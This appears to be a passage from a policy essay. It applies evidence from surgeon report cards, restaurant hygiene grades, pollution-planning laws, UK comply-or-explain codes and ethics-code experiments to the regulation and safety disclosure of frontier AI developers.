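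Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found a way to tell these apart. Earlier researchers had mostly studied patients whom surgeons had chosen to operate on. Dranove and colleagues instead studied elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994, using the records of about 1.8 million patients.

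After the report cards were introduced, bypass patients in the two states were roughly 4% to 5% less ill before surgery, relative to the trend elsewhere, as measured by their earlier hospital use. Surgeons performed more bypasses on healthier heart attack patients, but not on sicker ones. Among the sicker patients, the share readmitted with heart failure within a year rose by more than two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Hospital spending rose for both groups.

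Sicker patients as a whole did worse under the report cards, but among patients who had surgery, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. The published measure improved, and anyone who looked only at surgery patients would have thought the report cards were a success.

However, sicker patients also became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. The study covers at most the first four years of the report cards, so it would miss any later improvements in hospital care. Dranove and colleagues conclude only that the cards did more harm than good in the short run.

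An AI developer can improve its record in a similar way by choosing which tests to run and which models to release. California keeps reports about internal use confidential, so a developer would have a better public record if it held its most dangerous model in-house, though the model could still cause harm. Dranove and colleagues' solution works here too, so outsiders should judge a developer on all the powerful models it has trained, including those it hasn't released.

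Avoiding hard cases can be useful in AI, however, because a developer that decides not to train a dangerous model avoids the danger from that model, whereas a patient whom a surgeon turns away is still ill. A report card that made developers reluctant to build such models could do some good, as long as developers didn't hide the models instead.

### When disclosure changes conduct

Disclosure works best when the measure is simple, the people who see it can act on it, and the organization being scored can't easily manipulate it. The table compares the two cases with frontier AI.

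| | Restaurant grades | Surgeons' report cards | Frontier AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the measure simple? | Yes, one letter | Fairly, an adjusted death rate | No, long reports with no common scale |
| Can the audience act? | Yes, diners can eat elsewhere | Partly, since bypass surgery is usually planned but heart attacks are emergencies | Customers can switch, but many possible victims aren't customers |
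| Is the score hard to manipulate? | Mostly, because county inspectors set it | No, because surgeons choose their patients | No, because developers choose many of the tests |

The effect of disclosure can depend on how the information is presented. Dai and Luca (2020), in *Digitizing Disclosure*, tested this with San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores on Yelp, a review website. In an early version of the study, posting the scores reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the lowest-scoring restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert also became less likely to get another.

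A short, standard warning might likewise get more attention than the same fact on page 150 of an AI company's safety report. But catastrophic risk is hard to reduce to one grade when experts disagree about what the tests mean. Leslie doubted that grade cards would work everywhere. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers' customers want different things, and that insurers might aim for a good grade even if the criteria were wrong for them.

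Some restaurants withhold their hygiene grades when display is voluntary, although in theory disclosure shouldn't need a law. The cleanest restaurants would post their grades, the next cleanest would follow to avoid being mistaken for dirty ones, and eventually customers would assume the worst of any restaurant without a card. Los Angeles gives this theory some support, because scores rose by 3.25 points even where display was voluntary, but those restaurants may have been preparing for a mandatory rule. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that in Maricopa County, Arizona, which introduced voluntary grades in 2011, only 58% of inspections led to a grade being posted online. Customers evidently don't always avoid restaurants that withhold grades enough to make them all disclose. AI companies that published safety reports late or not at all seem to have expected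 a similarly weak response from their own customers.

Few buyers can judge an AI risk report, but others can interpret it for them. Ho (2012) argues in *Fudging the nudge* that publishing detailed inspection data lets intermediaries examine how well a grading system works and explain the results to consumers. METR and independent writers already do this for AI. They could do it better if companies published more of their test data, though some of that data would help attackers. Their readers also include investors, potential recruits and legislators, who may have more influence over a developer than an ordinary customer does.

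### Laws that make factories write a plan

Fourteen US states adopted laws in the 1990s that required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. A factory had to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures. The state did not tell it which equipment to install or how far to cut its pollution. Massachusetts and New Jersey, for example, did not require factories to carry out their plans.

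Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without these laws. Plants under the laws reduced their total toxic releases by more than other plants did. They were also more likely to prevent pollution at its source, for instance by using less of a chemical. Because Bennear followed plants over time, permanent differences between them are less likely to explain the result. Other changes in the same states, such as stricter enforcement of older pollution laws, are harder to rule out.

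This is encouraging for California's and New York's AI laws, which also let companies write their own plans and go further by requiring them to follow those plans. Writing a plan can make managers look for problems they had ignored. It may also reveal cheap improvements, since a factory that wastes less of a chemical has to buy less of it. Some AI safeguards may be similarly cheap. A company that maps who can reach its model weights may discover that hundreds of employees don't need access, which it can remove at little expense. But a company that accepts a three-month delay could lose its lead, and there is no similar reason to expect a planning duty alone to make it take that risk.

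Pollution is also easier to measure than AI risk. A regulator can add up the pounds of a chemical that thousands of factories release each year, but there is no agreed unit for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Even pollution figures depend on honest reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution prevention plans, argues that closer monitoring could make reported releases rise or fall, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports. A rise might therefore mean that factories were reporting more honestly, not that they were polluting more. Similarly, if AI companies report more incidents after a law takes effect, their models may not have become more dangerous.

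Voluntary programmes have sometimes worked too. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* finds that state pollution prevention programmes reduced toxic releases by 11% to 15% at nearly 6,500 plants. But *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) finds that members of Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme run by the US chemical industry's trade association, improved more slowly than other chemical companies. One possible reason is that weak performers could join for the good publicity without fear of being expelled. The White House accord and the Paris Call have the same weakness, since they set no penalties.

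### Codes that let companies comply or explain

Since the 1990s, companies listed on the London stock market have had to say whether they follow a national code of good governance. The code recommends, for example, that different people serve as chair and chief executive. A company may depart from a recommendation if it explains why, and shareholders decide whether the explanation is good enough.

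Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, examined 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the UK's corporate governance code rose over the period, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations that told shareholders little about the company's circumstances. For instance, a company might say that its arrangements were "appropriate" for its business without giving reasons that shareholders could check.

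The quality of the reasons seems to matter. In a related paper, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed better than the others, including those that simply complied. This supports letting companies depart from a general rule, but it doesn't prove that good explanations caused the better results, because well-run companies may both perform well and explain themselves well.

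Shareholders may not read the explanations closely. *Comply or Explain* (MacNeil and Li, 2006) suggests that investors tolerated departures from the code when a company's share price had done well. If AI investors behave the same way, they will be most forgiving of the developers whose models sell best, who may also have the most powerful models.

California's requirement that developers justify changes to their safety frameworks works in a similar way. The British experience suggests that many justifications will be vague unless someone with power over the company challenges them. A regulator could require a developer to name the evidence behind the change, estimate how much risk it adds, and say what would make the developer reverse it. Outsiders could then check the explanation against later events.

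British companies also start from one shared code, so readers can easily see where each company departs from it. AI developers write their own frameworks, so a developer that commits to little has few departures to explain. A common set of recommendations would make comply-or-explain more useful for AI, even if companies could still reject some of them. British shareholders can also vote against directors when they dislike an explanation, but most people whom an AI catastrophe would harm have no such vote.

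### Ethics codes for individual developers

The weakest way to apply a principle is to show it to people and hope that it changes their decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a large professional society whose code asks members to avoid harm and be honest. The researchers gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and told some of them to consider the code. That group's answers did not differ detectably from those of a control group that wasn't given this instruction.

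The study, which adapted an earlier experiment on ethical behaviour, had 168 participants, so it could have missed a small effect. It also measured what people said they would do in imaginary cases, where they had no job to lose and no manager pressing them to release a product.

A larger replication of a different experiment had a similar result. In 2008 Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that students who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments were less likely to cheat on a paid puzzle test. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) combined results from 19 laboratories that repeated the experiment with 4,674 participants in total, and found that the reminder did not reduce cheating. Recalling a religious text differs from reading a professional code, but the failed replication removes one of the better-known reasons to expect a brief moral reminder to work.

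These results suggest that publishing general principles may not be enough to restrain the people who build frontier models. Engineers who already care about safety may learn little from being told to avoid harm, and those who don't care may ignore it. A general code also doesn't settle the hardest question in the opening case, where the engineers may all agree that they should avoid harm but disagree about whether waiting three months would prevent any.

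But the experiments tested people who read a text and then decided alone. McNamara and colleagues' participants had no coworkers to remind them of it and didn't have to explain their decisions to anyone. A company's safety framework can work through other people, by assigning someone to run a test, requiring a second person's approval, or giving a worried engineer a rule to cite in a meeting. Karnofsky described this kind of effect among Anthropic's staff.
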